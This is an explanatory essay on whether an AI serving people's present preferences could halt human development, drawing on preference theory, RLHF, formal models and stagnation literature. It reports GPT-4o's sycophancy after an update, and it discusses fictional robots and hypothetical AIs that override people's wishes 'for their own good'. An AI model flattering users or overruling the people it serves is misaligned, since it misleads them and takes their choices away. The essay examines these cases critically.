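# Would an AI That Gives People What They Want Halt Human Development?

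## What does it mean for an AI to satisfy people's present preferences?

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment research tries to make AI systems act in line with what people want or value. Much of its literature deals with systems that pursue something their users never wanted. Another worry is about a very capable AI that works as intended and reliably gives people what they currently want. People have often learned skills, changed their moral views and made new culture because something was difficult or risky, or because they were unhappy with how things were. An AI that removed the difficulty and unhappiness might stop that growth without harming or coercing anyone.

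How serious the worry is depends partly on what counts as "what people want." Present preferences are what people want when developers build the AI or when it acts, as opposed to what they would come to want later or on reflection. Even after we choose one of those times, there are several ways to find out what a person wants, and they can give different answers about the same person.

### What a person does, says and endorses

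The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to somebody. "Ruth prefers playing to watching" can be true whether or not playing is the better way to spend an evening. It is also comparative, so Ruth's liking for playing is not a preference unless she likes something else less.

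Suppose Ruth wants to learn the piano. She has a keyboard in her living room, but every evening after work she sits on the sofa and watches videos.

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person chooses or does. Ruth reveals a preference for videos by spending her evenings watching them. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states. In the simplest version of the method, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, X counts as at least as good as Y for a person if she ever picks X from options that include Y.

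AI researchers usually work with a softer rule that leaves room for mistakes. The most common one, according to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability that a person makes choice c grows with the exponential of its expected utility:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here U(c) is how much the person values what the choice brings, E is the expected value, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β goes to infinity she always chooses what is best for her. If Ruth watches videos on nine evenings out of ten, the odds are 9 to 1, so β times the difference in utility equals ln 9, or about 2.2. A system that fits this rule to her evenings will rate videos above the piano and treat the tenth evening as noise.

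The rule allows only for random error, but Ruth's error, if it is one, may be systematic. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the general criticism that people deviate from their own best choice in regular ways, and that a model that leaves those out will get their preferences wrong. Ruth may also wrongly believe that adults can't learn an instrument, in which case we could infer little from her choice of the sofa about how she ranks playing against watching. Her evenings are still evidence, because some people who say they want to learn the piano would rather watch videos, and their behaviour is the best clue to that.

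A stated preference is what a person says she wants when asked. Ruth says the piano. Stated preferences have their own distortions. They tend to reflect ideals, intentions and socially desirable answers, according to *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which borrows the distinction between stated and revealed preferences from economics to study language models. People can also be bad at putting their wants into words. In an experiment reported in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), people conveyed their preferences to an AI either by writing a prompt or by making choices. As few as two choices predicted a person's preferences as well as the prompt she had written, and participants often picked the less accurate method when asked to judge between them. This supports using revealed preferences for prediction, but correctly predicting that Ruth will watch another video tomorrow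 does not settle whether she wants to spend her evenings that way.

A reflective preference is what a person endorses wanting after thinking it over. On a free Sunday, Ruth might conclude that she really does want to play the piano and watches videos mostly because she is tired. She might also conclude that the piano was her mother's ambition and that she is content with the videos. Either would be a reflective preference, so the term doesn't just mean the more wholesome option. Before that Sunday, she may not have had a settled preference. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that people rarely have ready-made preferences in new situations and form them by reflecting. Ruth's present preferences include the reflective preferences she has already formed, but not those she would form only if she stopped to think.

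Reflective preferences are distinct from second-order desires and extrapolated volition. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting to want to practise. Extrapolated volition is what a person would want if she knew more, thought better and were more the person she wishes to be. Unlike a reflective preference, it may be something she never comes to want.

The three readings can all be true and still disagree. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) describe preferences as layered. Immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values all operate at once and can conflict. How Ruth spends her evenings mostly shows her immediate wants. An AI that relies on this evidence will serve those wants well but may never learn about the other layers.

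### How AI systems learn from preferences today

Companies already train AI systems on human preference judgements, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks the technique into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then ask people which of several answers to the same question is better, and use the verdicts to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. Finally, they have the language model produce many answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards the answers that score well. The reward model captures how particular raters ranked particular answers on the day they did the work. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the raters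 for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, were about 40 contractors. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and usually only one of them judged each comparison. The paper describes the result as alignment to "a set of labelers' preferences", which the instructions and the setting of a paid job had influenced. Nobody asks the contractors a year later whether they still agree, though human preferences, in Lambert's words, "constantly drift".

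It matters in practice when people's preferences are measured. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes how the model's answers became overly supportive and disingenuous after an April 2025 update. The company used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and it concluded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" without fully accounting for how people's interactions with the chatbot change over time.

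It would be a stretch, though, to say that RLHF already produces the AI in the worry. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that raters typically judge things like how well a reply follows the instructions. A rater who prefers the clearer explanation of scales has expressed no view on whether Ruth should practise them. RLHF is also now only one part of training. Lambert describes a further stage that rewards answers a computer can check, as in mathematics, and says that the balance between human and AI-generated feedback in the latest models is unknown. Anthropic says that *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a written document of intended values, "plays a crucial role in our training process". Still, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) finds that preference-based training is the dominant technical approach, and objects that current methods treat preferences as uniform and static.

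### Fixed-target and updating AI

A fixed-target AI keeps serving the preferences recorded at one date. If Ruth set hers up during her video years, it would still be lining up videos after she had come to loathe them. An updating AI serves whatever people want at each moment, so when Ruth takes up the piano, it finds her a teacher. Real products fall somewhere between the two. The raters' judgements stay in a model until its developers train it again, while an assistant with a memory can revise its picture of a user from one conversation to the next.

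A mathematical model from Google DeepMind turns the difference into a single number. In Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero's *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), each simulated person has values V, and a personal assistant keeps a record M of them. At every step the assistant revises the record:

M(new) = (1 − λ) · M(old) + λ · V

At λ = 0 the record never changes, which makes the assistant a fixed-target AI. At λ = 1 it replaces the whole record with the person's current values each time, as an updating AI would. Meanwhile circumstances change. The person's values move towards whatever suits the new circumstances at a rate w, and contact with the assistant pulls them back towards the record with strength α. If circumstances drift at a steady speed, the person ends up trailing behind them by this many steps:

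(α + λ) / (λ · w)

With the paper's default settings (α and λ both 0.1, w at 0.05), the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 without any pull from the assistant. Raising λ to 1 nearly removes the assistant's effect, cutting the lag to 22, while lowering λ to 0.01 increases the lag to 220. At λ = 0 the gap never stops growing. This is a simple picture of value lock-in, in which a society's values can no longer change, or change only with great difficulty.

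These numbers come from equations, not from data about people. The model is built on the assumption that an assistant pulls its user back towards her past values. The simulated people keep up with a changing environment, which need not become morally better. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no prescriptive ethical claims. The model does show that if assistants have such a pull, a stale record makes it much worse.

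Fast updating also has a drawback, because people sometimes change their answers without changing their minds. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in things like years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 pairs, and six of them came back twice in every session. Among the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, over a period of up to two weeks, the answer to a repeated pair changed about 6 to 20% of the time, more often when the choice was hard. Some participants seemed to have simplified their reasoning to weigh fewer factors. Others seemed to vary at random, perhaps from fatigue or inattention.

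Two weeks is too short to show anything about moral growth over a lifetime, but the study does show a problem for an updating AI. With a high λ, it would follow every short-term fluctuation in people's preferences. It would need a low λ to average these out, and would then start to behave like the fixed-target AI.

Even an updating AI that solved this problem might hold people back by cushioning them against feedback from the world. In the formula, the lag is inversely proportional to w, which represents how strongly that feedback moves people to change, so halving w doubles the lag however quickly the assistant updates. Tomašev and colleagues hold w constant within each run, but an AI that cushioned people could well lower it. Whereas the fixed-target AI would freeze values directly, the updating AI leaves them free to change but may take away people's reasons for changing them. If Ruth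 never feels bored or embarrassed by her evenings, she may never want anything else, and the AI will have no new wants to follow.

### What a halt would look like

Human development covers growth in individual skill and character, in shared moral views, and in culture and knowledge. Change alone doesn't count as growth in any of these areas. For example, a person who changes her answer about kidney patients because of a coin flip hasn't grown.

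Individual development would have halted if adults generally stayed at whatever level of skill, patience or judgement they had when AI began helping them. Ruth giving up the piano would not count as a halt, particularly if she took up carpentry. It would be a sign of one if Ruth at seventy could do nothing that she couldn't do at thirty, and the same were true of many other people.

If moral development halted, one generation's moral opinions would still prevail several generations later, including opinions that its descendants would otherwise have come to find shameful. Kanwal and Tran cite Inglehart's argument that people's core values form under the conditions of their early life, and that a society's values shift as new generations replace old ones. On that account, shared views can change greatly even if few people ever change their minds. An AI could stop this change by continuing to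 act on the old generation's recorded preferences or, more subtly, by giving every generation the same comfortable childhood.

Cultural development would have halted if new work and knowledge stopped appearing, or if all of it was more of the same. Listeners might have an endless supply of new piano music in styles they already enjoy, while no new style took hold. In science, people might get excellent answers to their existing questions but stop asking new ones.

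One kind of development can stop while others continue. A person can become a fine pianist in a culture whose music hasn't changed for a century. Science can advance through the work of a few thousand people while nearly everyone else learns nothing. We can't infer much from either case about whether moral views are still changing.

### Granting wishes and overriding them

An older and more familiar fear about powerful AI is that it would keep people safe against their will. Such an AI might lock Ruth's keyboard because practice could strain her wrists. She would also fail to learn the piano then, but she could complain on the first evening that she wanted to play and the AI stopped her. When an AI lines up another good video because she would like one, neither she nor an observer has such a complaint. If something has gone wrong, it shows only over years, and perhaps only to someone who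 remembers what she had hoped to do. Whether she is worse off depends on what makes a life good for the person living it, which philosophers dispute.

The two cases can be hard to tell apart. Suppose the AI withholds the videos because it has worked out that Ruth, on reflection, wants to practise. If she asked for this on her free Sunday, the AI is carrying out her wish, even on the evening when she swears at it. If she never asked, and the AI itself decided which of her preferences should count, it has begun to overrule her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty for theories of welfare that count only some of a person's preferences, because paternalism is hard to avoid when somebody else selects which ones count.

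## Where does the fear of comfortable stagnation come from?

Writers worried that comfort would lead to stagnation long before AI existed. Most of the images people still use for this worry come from six works published between 1840 and 1992: a political treatise, a philosophical prophecy, three works of fiction and a book about the end of the Cold War. These works propose different causes of stagnation, though people often cite them together as if they made one prediction. An AI that served people's present preferences would bring about only some of those causes.

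### Losing abilities that nobody uses

In the part of *Democracy in America* published in 1840, the French politician Alexis de Tocqueville described a kind of oppression he could not name, which he thought would "degrade men without tormenting them". He imagined citizens who are equal, private and busy with small pleasures, under a government that looks after their security, foresees their needs, "facilitates their pleasures" and manages their main concerns. He compared this government to a parent who wants the children never to grow up.

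Tocqueville thought the damage came through small matters, because each time the government settles a minor question for a citizen, he has one less occasion to use his own judgement. He considered this more dangerous than obedience on great questions, which come up rarely and burden few people, whereas minor ones come up every day for everyone. People gradually stop exercising their will instead of rebelling, and lose the ability to think and act for themselves. Elections wouldn't prevent this, because people who have given up running their own affairs will also be bad at choosing who should run them. He therefore called such a state a "short-lived monster", and expected the nation either to create freer institutions or to submit to a single master.

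Like Tocqueville's government, an AI that grants wishes would provide help that makes a person's own effort unnecessary. But Tocqueville's government also covers society with small, complicated rules that constantly hold people back, and an AI that simply did what people asked would impose no such rules.

In *The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909), the helper is a machine. People live underground in separate rooms, and the Machine meets every need. Vashti, the main character, has buttons to call for food and music. She spends her days giving lectures and exchanging ideas with people she never meets in person, and she is content. Her son Kuno, who has found his way to the surface, warns her that the Machine is failing, but she dismisses the warning.

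In Forster's story, the people who tend the Machine each know their own task, but eventually nobody understands how the whole thing works. The repair apparatus itself begins to need repair. Listeners complain about faults in the music and then get used to them. Scholarship declines too, as lecturers come to distrust first-hand observation and prefer commentary on earlier commentary. When the Machine stops, everyone who depends on it dies, and only people living on the surface are left to rebuild.

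The disaster depends on the assumption that the Machine can't maintain itself, but the stagnation doesn't. If the Machine could maintain itself, Vashti might go on lecturing forever, and nobody would have a reason to find out what they had forgotten.

### Losing the wish for anything more

In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine* (1895), the cause of stagnation is biological. A traveller arrives in the year 802,701 and meets the Eloi, small, childlike people who have no work or disease and spend their days eating fruit, bathing and playing. When one gets a cramp while swimming and starts to drown, the others don't try to save her. The traveller first supposes that humanity had solved its problems. Strength and intelligence were useful when life was dangerous, but once everyone was safe, the weak got on as well as the strong, and those abilities faded over many generations. People's leftover energy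 went into art for a while and then ran out.

He has to give up half the theory when he finds the Morlocks, who live underground, descend from industrial workers, and eat the Eloi. One class had enjoyed the comfort at another's expense, so it had never been a triumph of all humanity. He keeps the idea that animals develop intelligence only where they face change and danger. Even if that is right, natural selection is slow, so the idea gives no reason to think that Ruth, our would-be pianist, or her grandchildren would be born less able because an AI made their lives easy. An AI could halt human development within a few generations only through people's habits or motives.

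The best-known version of this fear is mainly about motive. In the first part of Nietzsche's *Thus Spake Zarathustra*, written in 1883, the prophet addresses a crowd that is waiting for a tightrope walker. He tells them that humanity is something to surpass. He says the greatest thing they can experience is an hour of "great contempt", in which even their own happiness disgusts them, but they laugh at him.

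He then tries to shame them with a picture of the "last man". The last men of *Zarathustra's Prologue* say they have discovered happiness. They have left the regions where life is hard. They work because it passes the time, but take care that it doesn't hurt. They quarrel but soon make up, because quarrelling is bad for the stomach. They find it too much trouble to be rich or to rule anyone.

Nietzsche writes that the last man "can no longer despise himself". On this view, people create things because they find themselves lacking, so someone who is satisfied with himself has no reason to reach for anything. Nobody imposes this on the last men. Nietzsche describes them as "No shepherd, and one herd", and anyone who feels differently goes to the madhouse voluntarily. Their way of life doesn't ruin them either, since Nietzsche says that the last man lives longest and that his kind is as hard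 to get rid of as fleas.

The plan to shame the crowd fails. They interrupt with cheers, shout "make us into these last men!" and tell Zarathustra he can keep his Superman. This scene comes closer to the AI worry than any other in these works, because people hear a description of the comfortable life and ask for it without being forced or tricked. But they state this preference while laughing in a crowd, and Nietzsche gives us no way of knowing what any of them would say after calm reflection.

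People can also be too busy to want anything new. In an earlier chapter, Tocqueville described Americans with a little property who were always working to increase it and so dreaded any large upheaval. They constantly changed their laws but not their principles, and they spent their thought on "infinitely varying the consequences of known principles". He feared a time when people would regard every new theory as a danger, so that for all their activity "humanity will cease to advance". A society could be full of hard-working people and still have stopped developing culturally or morally.

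The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama took up Nietzsche's figure in *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992). He argued that liberal democracy no longer had a serious rival, and then asked whether it would satisfy its citizens. His answer relies on *thymos*, Plato's word for the part of the soul that wants recognition. Some people want to be recognised as equals, and others as superior. Liberal democracy offers everyone equal recognition but has trouble accommodating the desire to be superior. In Fukuyama's account, a population that lost this desire would consist of last men.

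Fukuyama doubted that everyone would stop striving. He pointed to the crowds who welcomed war in 1914, and to the French students of 1968, who rebelled although they were free and well off. He suggested that if people have no just cause left to fight for, some will fight against the just cause out of boredom. Striving also has safer outlets, such as business, sport and mountaineering. He had two opposing fears, that people might stop striving or that they might keep striving and wreck a good society. To the extent that the second is right, comfort produces discontent, and a permanent halt is less plausible.

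### Making people want what they get

In Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), the World State decides what people will want and then gives it to them. It grows its citizens in bottles and fits their intelligence to the jobs it has for them. It conditions them in infancy, teaches them slogans in their sleep and supplies a drug called soma for any unhappiness that remains. The literary scholar John Farrell notes in *Aldous Huxley and the Rebels against Happiness* (2023) that ordinary citizens also have no access to science, history or great literature, or to the solitude in which someone might produce them. Stagnation is a deliberate policy here, whereas in Forster it is an accident.

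Mustapha Mond, one of the state's Controllers, defends the policy in chapter 16 of *Brave New World*, when he receives three troublemakers in his study. One is John, known as the Savage, who grew up on a reservation reading Shakespeare. Mond has read Shakespeare too, and keeps a Bible in his safe. He admits that the state has given up great art, free science and religion, but argues that the sacrifice was worthwhile. He says that tragedies need unstable societies and that people who never lose anything have no use for God. Helmholtz, a slogan writer also in trouble, has already half conceded the point about art, since he thinks a writer has to be "hurt and upset" to find the really good phrases.

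Towards the end of his argument with Mond in *Brave New World*, the Savage says he wants God, poetry, danger, freedom, goodness and sin rather than comfort. Mond replies that he is claiming "the right to be unhappy", and lists what else comes with it, including old age, cancer, hunger, typhoid and torture. After a long silence, the Savage says he claims them all.

The scene is strong, but neither man asks whether a society could cure typhoid and keep poetry. In a later foreword, Huxley himself named this missing option as the story's most serious defect, since the Savage can choose only between "an insane life in Utopia" and a primitive life in a village.

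The Savage's story in *Brave New World* is also weak evidence against granting people's wishes, because his own wish is refused. He asks to go into exile with his friends, and Mond says no because he wants to continue the experiment. An AI that served the Savage's preferences would help him find the danger and literature he wants. The contented citizens are a closer match for the fear of stagnation, but the state conditioned them to want what it gives them. An AI could serve the wants people already have without conditioning anyone.

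### Where the accounts disagree

| | Are existing wants met, or manufactured? | May anyone leave? | Does the society last? | What stops growing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tocqueville (mild despotism) | Existing, alongside many petty restrictions | He describes no way out except political change | No | Judgement and self-government |
| Nietzsche | Existing; people choose comfort freely | Dissenters go to the madhouse voluntarily | Yes | Longing and creation |
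| Wells | Existing, until need itself disappears | There is nowhere else to go | For ages, then it decays | Intelligence and strength |
| Forster | Mostly existing | With a permit at first, later not at all | No | Practical understanding and new ideas |
| Huxley | Manufactured | The Controllers exile misfits to islands | Yes | Art, science and deep attachment |
| Fukuyama | Existing | Yes, it is a free society | Unclear; the bored may revolt | The ambition to excel |

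How long the society lasts depends mostly on whether it still needs capable people. Tocqueville's state needs sensible voters and Forster's Machine needs engineers, so both fail when the people in them decline. The last men need very little from one another, and Huxley's state breeds a clever caste to do its difficult work. A collapse would be terrible for those who lived through it, but it would at least end the stagnation, which could continue indefinitely in a stable society.

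In *Brave New World*, Mond tells his dissidents that exile is a reward, because the islands hold the most interesting people in the world. If the islanders are free to write and do research, art and science continue there, though their work never reaches the people at home.

The difference between losing an ability and losing a motive is probably the most important one for an AI. Someone who can no longer do things for herself may still want to, and if she says so, an updating AI could help her relearn. The last man has lost that wish, so he doesn't ask for help.

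### Robots that overrule people

Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947) is often mentioned alongside these works, but it describes a different problem. Its robots, the humanoids, follow a directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. At first they offer free help, and they do every job better than humans. Then they forbid anything that might cause an injury. People who keep resisting get brain surgery that makes them happy. By the end, the main character has nothing to do but sit with his hands folded.

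His life looks much like a last man's, and he has certainly stopped developing. But he and his neighbours want to do things for themselves, and the humanoids won't let them, just as the AI locks Ruth's keyboard to protect her wrists. A designer could fix this by making the robots give more weight to what people want. That wouldn't help Zarathustra's crowd, because they want to be last men.

Williamson's story comes close to Huxley's in two ways. People willingly accept the robots' help at the start, and surgery leaves objectors content. Patients surveyed afterwards would report that their preferences were being met.

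### What a story can be evidence of

Fiction can show that a scenario is coherent. Readers can picture the society of Nietzsche's last men, where everyone freely gets what they want, in some detail and still feel that something is missing. That feeling isn't proof of a loss, but it gives philosophers something to explain and some reason to doubt that nothing could be wrong with such a society.

A story can't show that the scenario is likely, even when it contains what looks like evidence. Mond tells the Savage that the Controllers once settled Cyprus with 22,000 members of the cleverest caste and left them to run it. Within six years they were fighting a civil war, which killed 19,000 of them. Huxley made up the result of this experiment, and he could as easily have had Cyprus flourish. In his last novel, *Island* (1962), he imagined contented people who still go on learning.

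Wells was more candid about this in *The Time Machine*. His traveller works out a theory of human decline in one evening, from the look of the people and the buildings, and later remarks that it was plausible in the way most wrong theories are. The number of such stories adds little evidence either, because a novel in which people became comfortable and took up useful hobbies would be hard to sell.

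Tocqueville and Fukuyama were writing about real societies, so we can check their claims against events. Tocqueville expected the leading opinions of democratic nations to become more fixed. But the United States abolished slavery 25 years after he published, and women won the vote nationally in 1920, so the country's principles seem to have kept changing. He did allow for an exception, writing that if America ever had great revolutions, they would come from the inequality between Black and white Americans. The Civil War fits that prediction well, but it leaves open his claim that people who are already comfortable seldom start such changes.

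### Is the fear a form of snobbery?

Some critics see contempt for ordinary people in this fear. Farrell makes this charge against Huxley in detail, describing his attitude to democratic mass culture as "patrician resentment". Huxley wrote that most human beings have always been "Babbits and peasants" (Babbitt is Sinclair Lewis's complacent businessman). At the time of *Brave New World*, he supported eugenics and thought that central control and propaganda might be necessary to save civilisation. In Farrell's reading, Huxley objected largely to the pandering to the masses.

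Huxley argued in one essay that some experiences are precious because only a minority can have them. This complaint is unrelated to a halt in development. If everyone learned the piano, playing it would be less of a distinction, but there would be far more pianists.

Nietzsche can also be criticized on this point. His last men live long, keep warm, settle their quarrels and have no poverty. Most people alive in 1883 would have considered that a great improvement, and such comfort is easier to look down on for someone who has never gone without it.

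A snob can still be right, but a better answer to the charge of snobbery is that several of these writers weren't criticizing ordinary people. Wells's Eloi are descended from the rich, and Forster's Vashti is a lecturer who prides herself on her ideas. Tocqueville was an aristocrat, but he had no hope of rebuilding an aristocratic society and said the task was to draw liberty from a democratic one. He presumably thought ordinary people were capable of running things, since his remedies would give them more practice at it through local bodies of private citizens, voluntary associations and a free press.

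Tocqueville also saw gains in democratic life. He observed in his closing survey that genius had become rarer but knowledge more widespread, that cruelty was almost unknown, and that life was longer and "extremely easy and tranquil". He added that such a society was perhaps less elevated than an aristocratic one, but more just.

The charge is still strong against anyone who measures development by great art and great individuals, since most lives fall short of that even without AI. It is much weaker against someone who measures development by whether people do what they themselves hoped to do. A critic can notice that Ruth wanted to play the piano without despising the videos she watches. But by that measure, a neighbour who never wanted to do anything except watch videos has lost nothing. To find a loss there, a critic has to hold that developing human capacities is good for people whether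 or not they want it, a view called perfectionism.

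## How could getting what one wants stop a person or a society from developing?

Wells and Forster could make their characters decline simply by writing that they did. Anyone who expects a real AI to have that effect needs an argument whose steps other people can check. One version has five premises:

1. People develop largely in response to unmet wants. (Empirical)
2. A capable AI meets wants before they prompt effort. (Empirical)
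3. Without effort, skills and institutions decay or stay still. (Empirical)
4. Satisfied people do not ask for this to change. (Empirical)
5. A lasting halt in development is bad, even if everyone has what they want. (Value)

If the four empirical premises are true, development stops and nobody restarts it. This is a problem only if the fifth premise is also true, and no experiment could confirm that one. On the preference-satisfaction account, a person's life goes better to the extent that she gets what she prefers. Someone who holds that view could accept the prediction and still not consider the outcome bad.

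If people develop largely because they lack something, giving them what they want would greatly slow their development. A complete halt would require the stronger premise that people develop only because they lack something. For example, Ruth might practise the piano partly because her playing embarrasses her at family parties and partly because she likes the sound. An AI that spares her the embarrassment doesn't affect the other reason, so she would practise less, but she would stop altogether only if embarrassment had been her whole motive.

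The claim that an AI meets wants before they prompt effort also applies to some wants more than others. If Ruth wants to hear a Schubert sonata, an AI can play it before she thinks of learning it. If she wants to play it herself, the AI can find her a teacher, but she still has to practise.

### How help replaces effort

Help can displace effort even when nobody intends it to. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, model a worker whose output depends on a total input x:

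x = e + h(s, a)

Here e is her effort, and h is the combined contribution of her skill s and the AI's assistance a. Each unit of effort is equally burdensome, but each extra unit of input adds less to output than the one before. She therefore works only until e + h reaches the total at which more effort stops being worthwhile. If that total is 10 and h is 6, she puts in 4 units of effort. If a better AI raises h to 9, she puts in 1.

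Skill in this model depends on past effort, so a worker who puts in 1 unit of effort ends up less skilled than one who puts in 4. Aouad and colleagues prove that better assistance can therefore lower long-run output, even though it helps workers at any given skill level. When people in the model differ in how well they handle unreliable AI answers, the population can split, with those who have an early advantage putting in more effort and pulling further ahead. An AI could then halt some people's development while others kept improving.

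More reliable AI makes this worse in one respect, because people need their skills less often and so get fewer chances to maintain them. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), which models a firm whose workers step in when the AI fails, calls this the automation paradox, an idea that goes back to the 1980s. The firm can preserve its workers' skills by keeping them involved, but it gets less work done while it does so. An AI designed to preserve Ruth's skills would face a similar tradeoff, because it would have to leave her some of the work she had asked it to do.

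Institutions depend on skills too. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses "enfeeblement" for the danger that people will lose the know-how to maintain their own civilisation and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, thinks people would lose more than know-how. Rousse describes an institution as a network of conversations in which people make requests and promises, judge one another's work and repair what goes wrong. If AI systems do the scheduling and coordinating, people get less practice at all of this, and the trust that grows out of it weakens. Tocqueville feared that a government that settled every small question would have much the same effect.

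People might stop developing through culture even if plenty of new work still appeared. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes an extreme case in which AI systems make culture mostly for one another, and it changes faster than humans can follow. Human participation might shrink to "behavioral management".

### Why nobody might complain

The assumption that satisfied people won't complain matters to the argument only if the AI updates its target, because an AI with a fixed target wouldn't respond to complaints.

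People might not complain about a loss because they haven't noticed it. In the model from *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026), someone who relies heavily enough on a tool still performs well while she has it, but her ability to manage without it collapses. She has little reason to discover this as long as the tool keeps working.

Rousse suggests a deeper reason. Before asking for change, a person has to be dissatisfied with her situation, and Rousse treats recognising this as part of a capacity to care, which weakens without practice. Another part of that capacity is putting a vague unease into words. For example, the phrase "sexual harassment" helped women organise against mistreatment that many of them had experienced at work. If an AI had quietly found each of those women a better job, they might never have told each other about the mistreatment.

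Rousse argues philosophically and does not measure whether caring fades in this way. Fukuyama's bored rebels are a reason to doubt that it does, since they were comfortable and still found something to fight against.

### Two dangers of strong help

In *Free to Optimize* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes two ways strong help can go wrong. A person can get the same result whatever she chooses, because the help determines the outcome. Or she can trust the help so much that she stops using her own strength, even though it would still make a difference.

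People who can rely on being provided for may stop developing, a danger familiar from rich families. Yudkowsky gives the example of children with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund, who could still achieve things but don't need to. He adds that not all of them end up idle, and that genes matter as well as surroundings. He rejects having an AI pretend it wouldn't rescue people in order to keep them trying, because people want to steer their own lives and not just believe that they do.

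Human helpers seldom cut the link between choice and outcome completely, because they can't foresee enough. To show how a far more intelligent helper could, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that wants someone to make at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will make $999,750 on her own, so it gives her $250 and leaves. On one view, she earned 99.975% of the money and the AI barely helped. But if she were going to do nothing, the AI would have predicted that and given her the full $1,000,000. Yudkowsky compares this with an AI that gives her $1,000,000 and lets her keep whatever she earns on top.

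| She earns | Top-up AI gives | Total | Flat-gift AI gives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $250 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

When she earns $999,750, the top-up is $250 and the flat gift is $1 million. The flat gift still interferes less with her life, because each dollar she earns makes her a dollar richer, whereas with the top-up AI she is no richer for anything she earns below $1 million.

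The result depends on the AI's foresight. If she did nothing after the AI handed over the $250 and left, she would have only $250, so the outcome seems to depend on her after all. The essay's reply is that a good enough predictor would have foreseen that she would do nothing and given her the million. The same reasoning leads some people to take only one box in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a predictor who has already decided how much money to put in a box by forecasting what you will do.

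The flat gift makes people's outcomes depend on their choices again, but it may do nothing about excessive trust. Someone who already has a million dollars might not care about a second million, just as the children with trust funds might not.

### Should only the result matter?

Yudkowsky also gives the case against his own view. Suppose one AI gives the woman $250 because that is all it has, and another gives her $250 because it has calculated exactly what she needs to reach the million. Either way, she does the same work and ends up with the same money. If only results matter, she has no reason to mind which AI helped her, and it seems strange for her welfare to depend on how a machine reached its decision.

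He thinks it depends on the goal. If he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't care whether he or an AI found the cure. But in their own lives, people also want to have achieved some of the results themselves, and he thinks an AI should respect that preference.

In the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord asked Yudkowsky how she can be having less fun in one case if her brain is in the same state in both. Yudkowsky replied that by "fun" he meant what is valuable in a life, and that someone in love with a convincing puppet has less of it than someone in love with a person, even if the two feel the same. His answer is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks that only experiences matter.

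Another commenter's objection is probably better. Even with the top-up AI, the woman still chooses whether to spend her life building a fortune or living idly on a gift. That choice matters if she cares how she gets rich, and if she doesn't, it's hard to see why she would mind how the AI decided on its gift.

The objection also limits how far an AI could stop her developing. It can add to her income, but unless it alters her brain, she still has to practise to gain a skill. She loses a financial reason to work but keeps any others she had.

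Yudkowsky's remedy is for a powerful AI to improve the rules people live under and otherwise leave them alone. He points out that people pray to gods for special treatment but don't ask gravity to ignore their aeroplanes. They know that gravity won't adapt to them, so they learn how it works and use it. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) had already suggested a small set of background rules that people could learn in a reasonable time. A commenter on the later essay doubted that rules good enough to improve human life could be that simple. The remedy also has a drawback for the AI's users, because the AI would have to turn down many requests for individual help.

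### A toy model of losing a skill

A small calculation shows how the damage depends on people's reasons for making an effort. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose Ruth is a good cook. Her skill starts at 100 and loses 10% each period, and her effort e adds to it:

skill next period = 0.9 × skill now + e

A woman cooks partly because she wants a good dinner and partly because she enjoys cooking. Each reason accounts for 5 of her 10 units of effort. If an AI serves the dinner she wants before she gets hungry enough to cook, it removes the first reason.

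| Effort each period | Skill after 1 period | After 10 | After 30 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (for dinner and for pleasure) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 (for pleasure alone) | 95 | 67 | 52 | 50 |
| 0 | 90 | 35 | 4 | 0 |

Her skill always moves toward ten times her effort, because at that level the 10% loss equals what the effort adds. If need accounts for half of her effort, removing it eventually halves her skill, but if need accounts for a tenth, she loses only a tenth. The argument therefore depends heavily on the word "largely" in the first premise, and experiments are needed to find out how much effort people make for its own sake.

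The model assumes that Ruth loses the same percentage of her skill at every level, that a given effort always adds the same amount, and that the AI teaches her nothing. A good AI tutor could help her learn more from the same effort. The model also leaves out that Ruth might spend the time she saves on another skill. Even her full effort of 10 units only keeps her skill at 100, and she would need more effort to exceed that level.

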